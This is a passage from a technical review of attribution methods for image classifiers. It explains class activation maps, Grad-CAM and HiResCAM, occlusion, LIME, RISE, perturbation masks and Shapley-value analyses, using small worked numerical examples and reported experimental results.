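Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of two cells each. The first responds to manes, with activations of 6 and 0 and a weight of 2 for "horse". The second responds to grass, with activations of 1 and 5 and a weight of −1. Both feature maps average 3, so the "horse" score is 2·3 − 1·3 = 3. The class activation map has the values 2·6 − 1·1 = 11 and 2·0 − 1·5 = −5, which also average 3. Setting both activations in the first cell to zero lowers the score by 5.5, which is 11 divided by the number of cells. At this layer, a cell's contribution to the score therefore equals the effect of removing it.

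The map differs between classes because each class has its own weights. For a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" marked the round upper part and the map for "palace" marked the flat lower part.

Many networks of the time did not end in the layers this method requires. Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers before the output of AlexNet and VGG with a convolutional layer and global average pooling, then retrained the networks. The map therefore explains the rebuilt network, which can differ from the original. They also removed some late layers from GoogLeNet to get a map of 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. The network's classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%, but the finer grid helped to draw rectangles around objects, and localization error fell from 60.09% to 56.40%.

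### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild the network. Where CAM uses a weight from the final layer, Grad-CAM uses a gradient. Let g(k,p) be the rate at which the class score changes with the activation A(k,p). Grad-CAM averages this gradient over all the cells of a feature map and uses the result as that map's weight:

α(k) = (1/Z) · Σp g(k,p)

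Grad-CAM(p) = max(0, Σk α(k)·A(k,p))

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. It works on VGG-16 with its three fully connected layers, where it produces a map of 14 by 14 cells. It also works on networks that write captions, where the score can be that of a word. The method sets negative values in the map to zero, which hides cells that lowered the score. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without this step the maps sometimes also marked objects of other classes. They also noticed that the maps closely resembled occlusion maps, which take far longer to compute.

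The average is a weak point, as Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, pointed out. A feature such as "fur" may raise the score in one place and have no effect, or the opposite effect, in another. Averaging erases this difference, and each feature map then enters the result with its original pattern, only scaled or inverted as a whole. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell before adding up the feature maps:

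HiResCAM(p) = Σk g(k,p)·A(k,p)

For display, both methods set negative values to zero and rescale the rest to lie between 0 and 1.

A feature map with two cells shows how Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can differ. The activations are (4, 4), and a fully connected layer gives the cells weights of (2, 0), so the score is 2·4 + 0·4 = 8. The gradient equals the weights, (2, 0), and its average is 1. Grad-CAM multiplies each activation by this average and gives (4, 4), which marks both cells equally. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and gives (8, 0). Setting the first cell to zero lowers the score to 0, while setting the second to zero leaves it at 8, so only the HiResCAM map correctly shows which cell this network uses.

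Weights of opposite sign cause a different error. If two cells have weights of (2, −2) and activations of (4, 1), the score is 6. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to zero, so its map is empty, even though the first cell raised the score by 8 and the second lowered it by 2.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM reproduces the score calculation in any network with a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer. Such a layer has a separate weight w(k,p) for each feature map and cell, and it computes

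S = b + Σp Σk w(k,p)·A(k,p)

where b is a constant. The gradient g(k,p) is then simply w(k,p). HiResCAM's value at cell p is the sum of w(k,p)·A(k,p) over all feature maps, which is the part of the score calculation that belongs to that cell. Adding up the cells and the constant gives the score. Grad-CAM replaces all the weights w(k,p) of a feature map with their average, so its values generally don't add up to the score.

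To see how much this matters in trained networks, Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one fully connected layer without global average pooling, and trained them on PASCAL VOC 2012. They measured the distance between each map and the cells' true contributions, where zero means they are identical. For the ResNet, Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, but this follows from the proof, because the true contributions are the same sums that HiResCAM computes.

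People would often choose the less accurate map. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps, and for most classes the workers judged the Grad-CAM map larger, smoother and more focused on the named object than the HiResCAM map. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet). Because the correct contributions are known here, this is direct evidence that a less accurate map can score higher on a localization test. The same tendency could mislead a doctor reading chest scans, where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

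Draelos and Carin note that Grad-CAM, unlike excitation backprop, passed earlier checks in which researchers randomized a network's weights. Those checks can't detect the averaging fault, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong cell.

### Why the two methods agree on a ResNet

The networks in that experiment were unusual. A standard ResNet, GoogLeNet or DenseNet has global average pooling before its one fully connected layer, and there the fault cannot occur at the last convolutional layer. The score is

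S = Σk w(k) · (1/Z) · Σp A(k,p)

so raising A(k,p) by one unit raises the score by w(k)/Z, whichever cell it is. The gradient is the same everywhere in a feature map, and averaging it changes nothing. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both give Σk (w(k)/Z)·A(k,p), which is the CAM map divided by Z. The constant factor disappears when the map is rescaled, so all three methods produce the same picture.

In the two-cell example, global average pooling would rule out weights of (2, 0), because it gives both cells the same weight. With a shared weight of 1, the score is again 8, every method gives (4, 4), and removing either cell lowers the score by 4.

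Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, reaches the same result using game theory. Cai treats the cells as players who jointly produce the class score, and assigns each player its Shapley value, which is its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the players could join. If the score is approximated linearly around the actual activations, a cell's Shapley value equals its HiResCAM value, and with global average pooling Grad-CAM gives the same values. This is consistent with the experiments in *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026), which compared several methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using networks that included three ResNets. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM had practically identical scores on every measure.

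In the ImageNet localization test by Mopuri and colleagues, Grad-CAM's error was far higher than CAM's on ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121. But the proof implies that if both methods use the last convolutional layer of the same network, their maps are identical up to scale wherever they are positive. The gap must therefore come from something else, such as a different layer or threshold, and is not evidence that CAM explains a ResNet better than Grad-CAM does. The thresholds in the original papers did differ, with rectangles drawn at 20% of the maximum for CAM and 15% for Grad-CAM.

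The agreement ends if someone applies the methods to an earlier layer of a ResNet, where the gradient varies from cell to cell. It also doesn't extend to VGG-16, which has two more fully connected layers before the one that produces the scores. Draelos and Carin say that neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee there. Suppose a cell has an activation of 9, but the later layers cap it at 5. Changing the activation slightly doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero and HiResCAM assigns the cell no importance, although removing it would lower the score by 5. To measure how wrong such maps can be, researchers have used networks whose output does not depend on part of the image.

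### From cells to pixels

Even a perfect division of the score among cells doesn't identify the pixels that mattered, because each cell's receptive field is much larger than the patch it covers in the heatmap. Software makes the heatmap by enlarging the grid of cells to the size of the image and laying it on top. In a ResNet with a 7 by 7 map and a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell covers a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, but its value also depends on pixels outside that patch.

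In VGG-16, each cell of the 14 by 14 map sits over a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, but the convolutional and pooling layers give it a receptive field of 196 by 196 pixels, about 150 times the area of the patch. The value of a cell in the middle can therefore depend on almost anything in the photograph.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the worst case, in which the map gives no importance to the pixel responsible for the prediction. For example, a neuron in the last layer might respond to a watermark 80 pixels away from the image patch at the neuron's own position. If that patch shows a horse's shoulder, the heatmap marks the shoulder. HiResCAM's guarantee still holds, because the feature-map cell containing that neuron did supply the score, but a reader would conclude that the network had recognized the horse.

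The network may still depend on pixels where the map is dark, because a dark area means only that the cells above it supplied little or negative evidence, and the pixels underneath can influence the output through cells elsewhere. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) shows that CAM fails the requirement that a map should not be zero at a pixel if changing that pixel changes the output.

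*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) builds on an earlier finding that pixels at the centre of a receptive field have the most influence, which falls off in a bell shape towards the edges. Ordinary enlargement blends only neighbouring cells, so the paper proposes spreading each cell's value over the image as a wide, bell-shaped bump. This represents the blur more accurately, but it assumes that the most influential pixels lie directly under the cell.

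Zhang and Günther tested the assumption that each cell in the last layer represents the image patch beneath it. For one cell at a time, they changed the image in up to 500 small steps to push all of the cell's activations towards zero, then recorded which pixels had changed. With ResNet-101 and a photograph of a bear, some cells corresponded to a small part such as an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In two deep face-recognition networks, cells in the top row depended on the centre of the face. A heatmap that places those cells' activations at the top of the image would miss this shift. In a shallower network, the cells corresponded more closely to the patches beneath them.

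Zhang and Günther conclude that CAM-based maps are unreliable for deep networks. Their examples show that a cell can depend on pixels outside its own patch, but they cover only a few images. The procedure also finds the pixels that could most easily change a cell, which are not necessarily the ones that produced its original value. It is still unknown how often the displacement is large enough to mislead someone.

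FAME avoids enlargement by applying the same small steps to the class score and mapping the pixels that change. In the paper that proposes FAME, removing the 10% of pixels it ranked highest damaged the prediction more than removing Grad-CAM's top 10% (a score of 0.43 against 0.27). When 50% were removed, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead.

One could instead compute the map from an earlier layer, which has smaller receptive fields and a finer grid. LayerCAM does this for several layers, setting negative gradients to zero, multiplying each activation by its own gradient, and combining the results. But the map then no longer divides the score exactly among locations, because many nonlinear layers lie between it and the output. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on such methods, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) warn that finer resolution can amplify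 noise and that a sharp map can be unfaithful.

### Other ways to weight the feature maps

Most methods in this family keep the weighted sum of feature maps and change how they compute the weights. Grad-CAM++, by Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), takes a weighted average of only the positive gradients, so that features covering a small area stay visible. In their example, three feature maps detect parts of an object in 15, 4 and 2 of 80 cells, and the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part almost disappears, while Grad-CAM++ gives each map a weight of 1.

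This is the same averaging fault. HiResCAM would also give every detected cell the same value (1 × 1), and a network with global average pooling could not produce gradients with this pattern. On a standard ResNet, Grad-CAM++ still differs from Grad-CAM because it ignores feature maps that count against the class, which Cai considers a mistake. Cai generated maps for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, on a photograph of a cat and a dog. The network ranked the orchid as the least likely class for that photograph. A good map should not focus on either animal, but Cai lists Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM among the methods that can do so.

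Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM set the weights by perturbation instead of gradients. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the image and multiplies the two, so that only the areas where the feature was active stay visible. It then runs the network on this masked image and bases the feature map's weight on the resulting class score. Ablation-CAM switches off one feature map at a time, without changing the image, and uses the drop in the class score as the weight. Neither method is therefore fully independent of the perturbation tests used to check attribution maps, and Score-CAM in particular shares their problem of how a network reacts to a partly hidden image.

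In a network with global average pooling and one fully connected layer, switching off feature map k lowers the class score by w(k) times the map's average activation. Ablation-CAM multiplies the map's activations by this drop, so a strongly active feature counts twice, once in its weight and once in the map. The resulting heatmap can be useful, but unlike CAM's, it does not divide the class score among the cells.

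In networks with more layers after the feature maps, redundancy causes a problem similar to the one with the horse's head and legs. In *FD-CAM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) found that many feature maps in VGG-16 are nearly identical. If any one of them is enough for the network's prediction, switching off a single map hardly changes the score, so they all get low weights. The researchers instead switch off each map together with the 5% of maps most similar to it, then measure the score again with only that group switched on. They combine the average of the two effects with Grad-CAM's weights. They also point out that score-based weights work poorly for unlikely classes. In a photograph that VGG-16 labelled "dog" with a probability of 97%, the score for "cat" was so low that masking could hardly change it.

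Score-CAM is slow because it runs the network once per feature map. Cai reports that with ResNet-50, it needs more than 32 hours to process the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, while Grad-CAM needs 30 minutes.

Another choice is which number to explain. Like fixations, maps based on the class score include evidence that rival classes share. Cai proves that if Grad-CAM uses the probability after softmax instead, its map for class c, before negative values are set to zero, is proportional to

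Σj p(j)·(E(c) − E(j))

where j runs over the other classes, p(j) is the probability of class j, and E is the ordinary Grad-CAM map for a class. Evidence that two classes share cancels out, much as it does in the contrastive version of excitation backprop. In one photograph, ResNet-18's ordinary map for "tiger cat" also marked a boxer dog, and the map based on the probability did not. But when the network is almost certain, the probabilities of all the other classes are close to zero and the map vanishes. This happened with a photograph of an axolotl, which the network recognized with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Cai avoids the problem by adding the class score to the logarithm of the probability. Finer-CAM, one of the newer methods in the review by Eshghi and colleagues, makes the comparison explicit by explaining why one class scored higher than a chosen similar class.

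### Region-CAM and the return of averaging

Some recent variants aim to cover the whole object. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) produces maps intended as training data for segmentation when only class labels are available. It adds up the positive gradients at each position in several layers, instead of using gradients to weight activations, and then combines the layers by addition. It also sorts the positions in a layer into 10 groups with similar activations, which tend to follow the outlines of objects, and replaces each importance value with its group's average. Repeating this step from deeper to shallower layers spreads importance from a distinctive part to everything that resembles it.

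This works well for outlining objects. On the PASCAL VOC 2012 training images, the overlap with hand-drawn outlines was 60.1% for Region-CAM, 54.0% for LayerCAM, 46.5% for CAM and 44.8% for Grad-CAM. The averaging is harder to justify as an explanation of the decision. In the two-cell example, both cells have an activation of 4, so they would fall into the same group. Their gradients of 2 and 0 would both become 1, and the cell that had no effect on the score would again look as important as the one that produced all of it.

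Cai and Abhayaratne also report an occlusion experiment in which Region-CAM does best. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they covered the region where the map exceeded 85% of its maximum and ran VGG-16 again. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 57.2% with Region-CAM, 62.5% with Grad-CAM, 65.3% with Grad-CAM++ and 68.5% with LayerCAM. They take this as evidence that Region-CAM finds the most important regions more accurately. But a fixed threshold lets the size of the covered region vary between methods. Region-CAM gives whole groups of positions the same value, so a large area can pass 85% at once, whereas Cai and Abhayaratne observe that only a few points in a LayerCAM map keep high values. Covering more of an image usually lowers accuracy more, wherever the patch is, so a fair comparison would cover the same number of pixels for every method.

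## How do occlusion and perturbation measure a region's relevance?

Occlusion directly measures the effect of removing a region. It needs no access to the network's internals, so it works even on a commercial classifier available only through a website. But the result depends on the size and content of the covering patch, and on which other parts of the image are still visible.

### The sliding grey square

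Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether their network located objects or relied on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball".

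If f is the network's output for one class and x is the image, the relevance of a patch is

R = f(x) − f(x with the patch replaced)

A positive value means the patch supported the class. The output f can be the class score or, as in Zeiler and Fergus's experiment, the probability.

In one photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel. Removing a region that causes a strong activation may therefore not change the class probability much, because later layers may give that activation little weight.

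The number of forward passes needed for an occlusion map depends on the stride, which is how far the square moves at each step. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a 64 by 64 pixel square with a stride of 8 pixels on images of 224 by 224 pixels. The square fits in (224 − 64)/8 + 1 = 21 positions in each direction, so a map takes 21 × 21 = 441 forward passes, plus one for the original image. A stride of 4 would take 1,681. Samek and colleagues used a smaller square of 32 by 32 pixels with a stride of 16, which needs only 169 positions. With VGG-16, they produced 2.4 occlusion maps per second, compared with 204 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network.

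### How patch size changes the map

Ancona and colleagues covered parts of one photograph with grey squares of several sizes, and the resulting map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. Selvaraju and colleagues tried six sizes, from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels, on a picture of a tiger cat and preferred 35 by 35 because the map looked both sharp and smooth. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing an illustration, but they don't show that 35 pixels is the right scale for describing the network's decision.

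Blur explains part of the difference. With Petsiuk and colleagues' settings, most pixels are each covered by 64 patches. A map that gives each pixel the average result of the patches covering it spreads a single important pixel into a square 120 pixels wide, more than half the width of the image.

The rest comes from interactions between neighbouring regions. Suppose the horse score is the larger of two numbers, 8 from the left half of the head and 7 from the right half, and a covered half counts as zero. A small patch that covers one half at a time gives a relevance of 1 for the left half and 0 for the right, while a large patch that covers both gives 8. If the score is instead the smaller of the two numbers, the small patch gives 7 for each half, and the large patch also gives 7. So one cannot calculate the effect of a large patch by adding or averaging the effects of small ones.

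In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) found that removing even one pixel measurably changed AlexNet's prediction, though they had expected no effect. At that scale, they found it hard to make sense of which pixels counted for the class and which against it. They settled on patches of 10 by 10 pixels, much smaller than those Selvaraju and colleagues preferred.

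### Averaging over plausible replacements

A grey square is itself something the network can react to. Prediction difference analysis, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, fills the patch with many plausible contents instead and averages the resulting probabilities:

p(c | patch unknown) = Σv p(v | rest of the image) · p(c | image with v in the patch)

Here c is the class and v runs over everything the patch could contain. That sum has far too many terms to compute, so the method draws 10 samples for each patch. The simpler version copies the samples from the same position in other photographs. The better version uses a statistical model of small image patches to generate a 10 by 10 patch that fits the pixels bordering it.

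They then compare the odds of the class, p/(1 − p), before and after the removal:

weight of evidence = log2(odds before) − log2(odds after)

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1 and the weight of evidence is 2. A fall from 0.99 to 0.96 also gives a weight of about 2, although the probability drops by only 0.03.

Replacing a patch with samples that fit its surroundings makes the map show what the patch adds to those surroundings, which can be much less than what the network uses from it. If the network relies on a patch of a horse's flank that is easy to predict from the pixels around it, the samples will look much like the original and the patch will get almost no relevance. Zintgraf and colleagues consider this an advantage, because such pixels are redundant.

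The choice between class score and probability matters here, as it does for Grad-CAM. For a photograph of an elephant, the three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps for their class scores looked similar, but the maps for their probabilities differed, and the ears were crucial for telling the three classes apart. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the face supported the prediction while parts of the body counted against it. Zintgraf and colleagues think the white body supported the second-ranked class, "white wolf".

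The method is slow. A 10 × 10 window fits in 215 × 215 positions on a 224 × 224 image, so drawing 10 samples at each position takes more than 460,000 forward passes. One map took 20 minutes with AlexNet and 70 minutes with VGG-16 on the hardware of the time. Ancona and colleagues considered the method only marginally better than using a fixed baseline, and used plain occlusion for their own comparison.

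### LIME and RISE use many random masks

Covering one patch at a time cannot measure a patch's effect when other parts of the image are hidden too, so two popular methods hide many random combinations of regions.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It greys out a random selection of them, runs the network, and repeats this many times. Each masked image is described by a list z of ones and zeros that records which superpixels are visible. LIME then looks for a weight for each superpixel, collected in a list w, that makes this sum as small as possible:

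Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w·z)²

Here f(z) is the network's output for the masked image and w·z is the total weight of the visible superpixels. The factor π(z) gives more influence to masked images that are closer to the original. LIME also limits how many superpixels can have a nonzero weight. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed 10 in their example with Google's Inception network.

In the horse example, the score is the larger of 8 from the head and 7 from the legs, so it is 8 with both visible, 8 with only the head, 7 with only the legs and 0 with neither. Fitting a weighted sum plus a constant to these four cases, all counted equally, gives 4.5 for the head, 3.5 for the legs and a constant of 1.75. The legs now get credit, although covering them alone doesn't change the score. But the fit is off by 1.75 in every case.

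Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the network is highly nonlinear even near the image. They suggest measuring how well the fitted model reproduces the network's outputs on the masked images. Anyone who uses LIME should report this measurement, because a poor fit can still produce a tidy relevance map.

RISE skips the fitting. Its importance for a pixel is the average output over all the random masks that leave the pixel visible. In practice, Petsiuk and colleagues estimate it from N masks as

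S(pixel) ≈ (1 / (E[M]·N)) · Σi f(x ⊙ Mi) · Mi(pixel)

Mi(pixel) is 1 if mask i leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it turns the pixel black, x ⊙ Mi is the masked image, and E[M] is the average value of the masks. To make a mask, RISE switches each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crops a 224 by 224 area at a random offset. The smooth enlargement gives the masks soft edges, with values between 0 and 1. Each grid cell becomes 32 pixels wide, so RISE has a built-in scale, much like the patch size in occlusion.

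A RISE value is an average rather than a difference, so a pixel's relevance is how far its value lies above or below the overall average. In the horse example, the four cases average 5.75, so a patch of grass with no effect would get 5.75, not zero. The head gets 8, the average of the two cases that include it, and the legs get 7.5. These values are 2.25 and 1.75 above the overall average, exactly half the weights from the linear fit.

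Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and some of their maps were still noisy. In a photograph of sheep, ResNet-50 also detected a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. In the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007, RISE scored 87.3% with VGG-16, compared with 80.0% for c-MWP. With ResNet-50 it scored 88.9%, slightly below c-MWP (89.2%) and CAM (90.6%). A method without access to the network's internals can therefore find objects about as well as methods that have that access.

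The number of masks remains a practical problem. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that RISE needs thousands of them, each with its own forward pass, and that pathology images are often very large. But RISE works the same way on every kind of network. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it with 4,000 masks as a control, to separate differences between networks from differences between explanation methods.

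### Meaningful and extremal perturbations search for one mask

Instead of averaging over random masks, one can search for a single mask with a large effect. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel a value m between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). In their "deletion game", they look for the mask that minimizes

λ · Σ(1 − m) + f(x masked by m)

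The first term is a penalty for removing pixels, and the second is the probability of the class. The result should be a small region whose removal destroys the prediction. The "preservation game" instead minimizes λ · Σm − f(x masked by m) to find a small region that is enough to keep the prediction. The two games correspond to the removal and sufficiency meanings of "drive", so they can pick different regions of the same photograph.

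The search changes the mask in small steps that follow the gradient, so unlike occlusion it needs access to the network's internals. It can also find masks that make the network fail without hiding the object. In a photograph of a cup, an unrestricted mask added fine swirls along the rim that made the network fail. In another picture, the mask added sharp shapes to the sky and left the object, a pole, in place. Fong and Vedaldi therefore blur pixels instead of blacking them out, learn a coarse 28 by 28 mask and enlarge it, shift it randomly by a few pixels during the search, and penalize abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values.

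With these restrictions, they compared their mask with excitation backprop on a photograph of a truck. The contrastive version, c-MWP, had highlighted the rear bumper, but perturbing a box around the bumper raised the probability of the truck class from 0.717 to 0.850. Perturbing a box chosen from their own mask lowered it substantially. The drop is unsurprising, since the search was designed to lower that probability. The increase is more informative, because the bumper was supposed to support the truck class.

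Another difficulty is that the choice of mask depends on the penalty λ, and nothing about the network determines the right value of λ. Suppose removing 5% of the image lowers the probability to 0.3, and removing 10% lowers it to 0.1. If λ adds 0.02 for each percent removed, the totals are 0.40 and 0.30, so the method selects the larger mask. If λ adds 0.05, the totals are 0.55 and 0.60, so it selects the smaller mask.

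Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, remove this choice by fixing the area. For each fraction a of the image, they look for the smooth mask of that size that preserves the class score best:

m(a) = the mask with area a that maximizes f(x masked by m)

They then take the smallest area at which the score reaches a chosen level f0:

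a* = min { a : f(x masked by m(a)) ≥ f0 }

To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask's values and penalizes any difference from a list with the right number of zeros and ones. In the experiments, f0 was the class score of the original image. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image and blurring the rest gave a higher score than the whole photograph, presumably because the blur removed evidence against the class.

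Fong and colleagues point out that such a mask describes more than one image, because it implies that no smaller mask would reach the same score. This follows from the definition, but it is only approximately true of the masks they compute. The search may miss the best mask of a given size, it considers only smooth masks, and they tried only six areas: 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A result of 20% therefore means the best mask they found at 10% did not reach the score, and the true minimum could be anywhere between 10% and 20%.

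The methods differ in what they remove and how they fill the gap, and their published settings need very different amounts of computation:

| Method | Replacement | What it removes | Computation for one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (64-pixel patch, stride 8) | Grey or black | One patch at a time | 442 forward passes |
| Prediction difference analysis | Sampled image content | One patch at a time | About 460,000 forward passes |
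| LIME, as Petsiuk and colleagues ran it | Grey | Random sets of superpixels | 1,000 forward passes |
| RISE | Black | Random sets of grid cells | 4,000 to 8,000 forward passes |
| Meaningful perturbation | Usually blur | One optimized region | 300 search steps |
| Extremal perturbation | Blur | Everything outside one optimized region | 1,600 search steps for each area |

Each search step also requires a backward pass to compute the gradient.

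### Occlusion as one term of a Shapley value

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe 26 explanation methods, including most of those in the table, by three choices: how to remove features, which output to observe, and how to summarize the results. To summarize the results, they favour the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over all orders of removal. Cai used the same average to analyse class activation maps.

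Divide the image into n regions, and let v(S) be the class score when only the regions in the set S are visible. The Shapley value of region i is

φ(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! · (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] · ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of regions other than i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of regions in S. Each term is the change in the score when region i joins the regions in S, multiplied by the weight in square brackets. That weight is the share of all orderings of the regions in which exactly the regions in S come before region i.

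Ordinary occlusion uses only the term in which S contains all the other regions. The change in that term is the score of the whole image minus the score with only region i covered. Its weight is (n − 1)!·0!/n! = 1/n, but occlusion gives it a weight of 1. Occlusion leaves out the other terms, including the one in which S is empty, which measures how much the baseline's score changes when region i alone is added.

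With two regions, a region's Shapley value is the average of how much the score drops when the region is covered and how much the region adds on its own. Suppose the horse score is the larger of 8 for the head and 7 for the legs. Covering the head lowers the score by 1, and the head alone adds 8, so its Shapley value is (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5. For the legs it is (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5. The Shapley values add up to the full score of 8, but the occlusion results add up to only 1. If the score is instead the smaller of the two numbers, occlusion gives each part 7, which adds up to 14 although the score is only 7, and the Shapley values are 3.5 each. Occlusion can thus understate or overstate how much the regions contribute together.

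According to Samek and colleagues, only the Shapley value has all four of these properties: the values add up to the total effect, interchangeable regions get equal values, a region that never changes the score gets zero, and the values for a sum of two scores are the sums of the separate values. These properties apply only after someone has defined v. Sarpong and Commey say this definition is often the most consequential choice, because v(S) depends on what fills the hidden regions. Filling the hidden regions with content chosen independently of the visible ones gives different Shapley values from filling them with content that fits the visible ones, unless the features are statistically independent, which neighbouring parts of a photograph rarely are.

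Calculating Shapley values exactly is also impractical for most images. A grid of 7 by 7 regions has 2^49 subsets, about 560 trillion. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, samples some of these subsets and fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs. It works like LIME, but weights the samples so that the fitted coefficients approach the Shapley values.

### Single pixels and groups of pixels

Ancona and colleagues give an example in which a method that tests pixels one at a time performs worse than one that changes them together. Integrated gradients scores each pixel by multiplying the difference between its value and the baseline by the average gradient of the class score along a straight path from the baseline image to the real one. Occluding a single pixel gives a similar product, but only that pixel moves away from the baseline while the others keep their real values.

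One study applied occlusion and integrated gradients to a small CNN that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high values to the empty space in the middle, but occlusion did not. The study then removed pixels in the order of each map, highest first, and measured the class score. Removing pixels in the occlusion order had the larger effect on the score at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients order had the larger effect.

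Their explanation is that many central pixels are redundant, so removing any one of them hardly matters, but removing several together does. A made-up score reproduces the pattern. Suppose 30 central pixels supply 1 point each, but a later layer caps their total at 10, and 20 other pixels supply 0.2 points each with no cap. Occlusion gives each central pixel 0 and each of the others 0.2. Integrated gradients gives each central pixel 1/3, because the cap takes effect a third of the way along the path. The first 20 removals in the occlusion order lower the score by 4 points. The first 20 in the integrated-gradients order change nothing, but the next ten lower the score by 1 point each, so the total drop exceeds that of the occlusion order at the 25th removal.

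To test this idea more widely, Ancona and colleagues defined a property called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every group of n pixels, the attributions add up to the effect of removing the whole group:

Σ over the group of R(i) = f(x) − f(x with the group set to zero)

Single-pixel occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. Integrated gradients satisfies Sensitivity-n when n is the total number of pixels, because its attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's.

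They prove that the methods they compare all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly. Linear models meet this condition because each feature has its own term in the sum, as in the savings example. For a nonlinear model, they argue that there must be two pixels whose joint removal has a different effect from the sum of their separate removals. Sensitivity-1 requires each pixel's attribution to equal the effect of removing it alone, and Sensitivity-2 requires the two attributions to add up to the effect of removing both, so no attributions can satisfy both properties.

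The last step of the proof is slightly too strong. A score of x1² + x2² is not linear, but its pixels don't interact, so single-pixel occlusion gives correct totals for every group. The theorem still holds because another method in the comparison, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, gives 2·x1² instead of x1². Some interactions appear only when larger groups are removed. If any one of three regions is enough for the full score, removing one or two changes nothing, so adding their individual effects gives the wrong total only when all three are removed. For occlusion effects to add up correctly, regions must therefore contribute to the score independently of one another.

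Since no method can pass for every n on an ordinary CNN, Ancona and colleagues measured how badly each one fails. For each image and value of n, they drew 100 random groups of n pixels and computed the correlation between the summed attributions and the actual change in the score. They varied n from one to about 80% of all features and averaged the results over about 1,000 samples per dataset. They used MNIST, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, ImageNet photographs with the Inception V3 network, and film reviews.

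Single-pixel occlusion had a perfect correlation at n = 1, but the correlation fell steadily as n grew in every experiment. On simple networks, it stayed fairly high even for medium-sized groups. Ancona and colleagues recommend occlusion for finding the few most important pixels, and integrated gradients or similar methods for effects that involve many pixels. With Inception V3, however, the gradient-based methods poorly predicted whether a pixel counted for or against the class. On the film reviews, a shallow network behaved almost linearly, and all the methods gave nearly the same, almost perfect results.

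A high correlation is a weaker result than Sensitivity-n itself, because attributions that always added up to half the true effect would still correlate with it perfectly. The pixels in each group were also scattered at random over the image, while a person usually wants to know about a connected region such as a horse's head. Neighbouring pixels often carry the same evidence, so single-pixel attributions could predict the effect of covering the head much less accurately than the effect of removing the same number of scattered pixels.

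## When is a region a cause of the decision?

Covering one region at a time can miss redundant evidence, such as when either a horse's head or its legs would be enough for the label "horse". Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality handles such cases. It concerns the causes of a single event, such as the label given to one photograph, rather than general laws such as "smoking causes cancer". Halpern and Hana Chockler applied the theory to image classifiers, and Chockler's group at King's College London has built software based on it.

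### From votes to pixels

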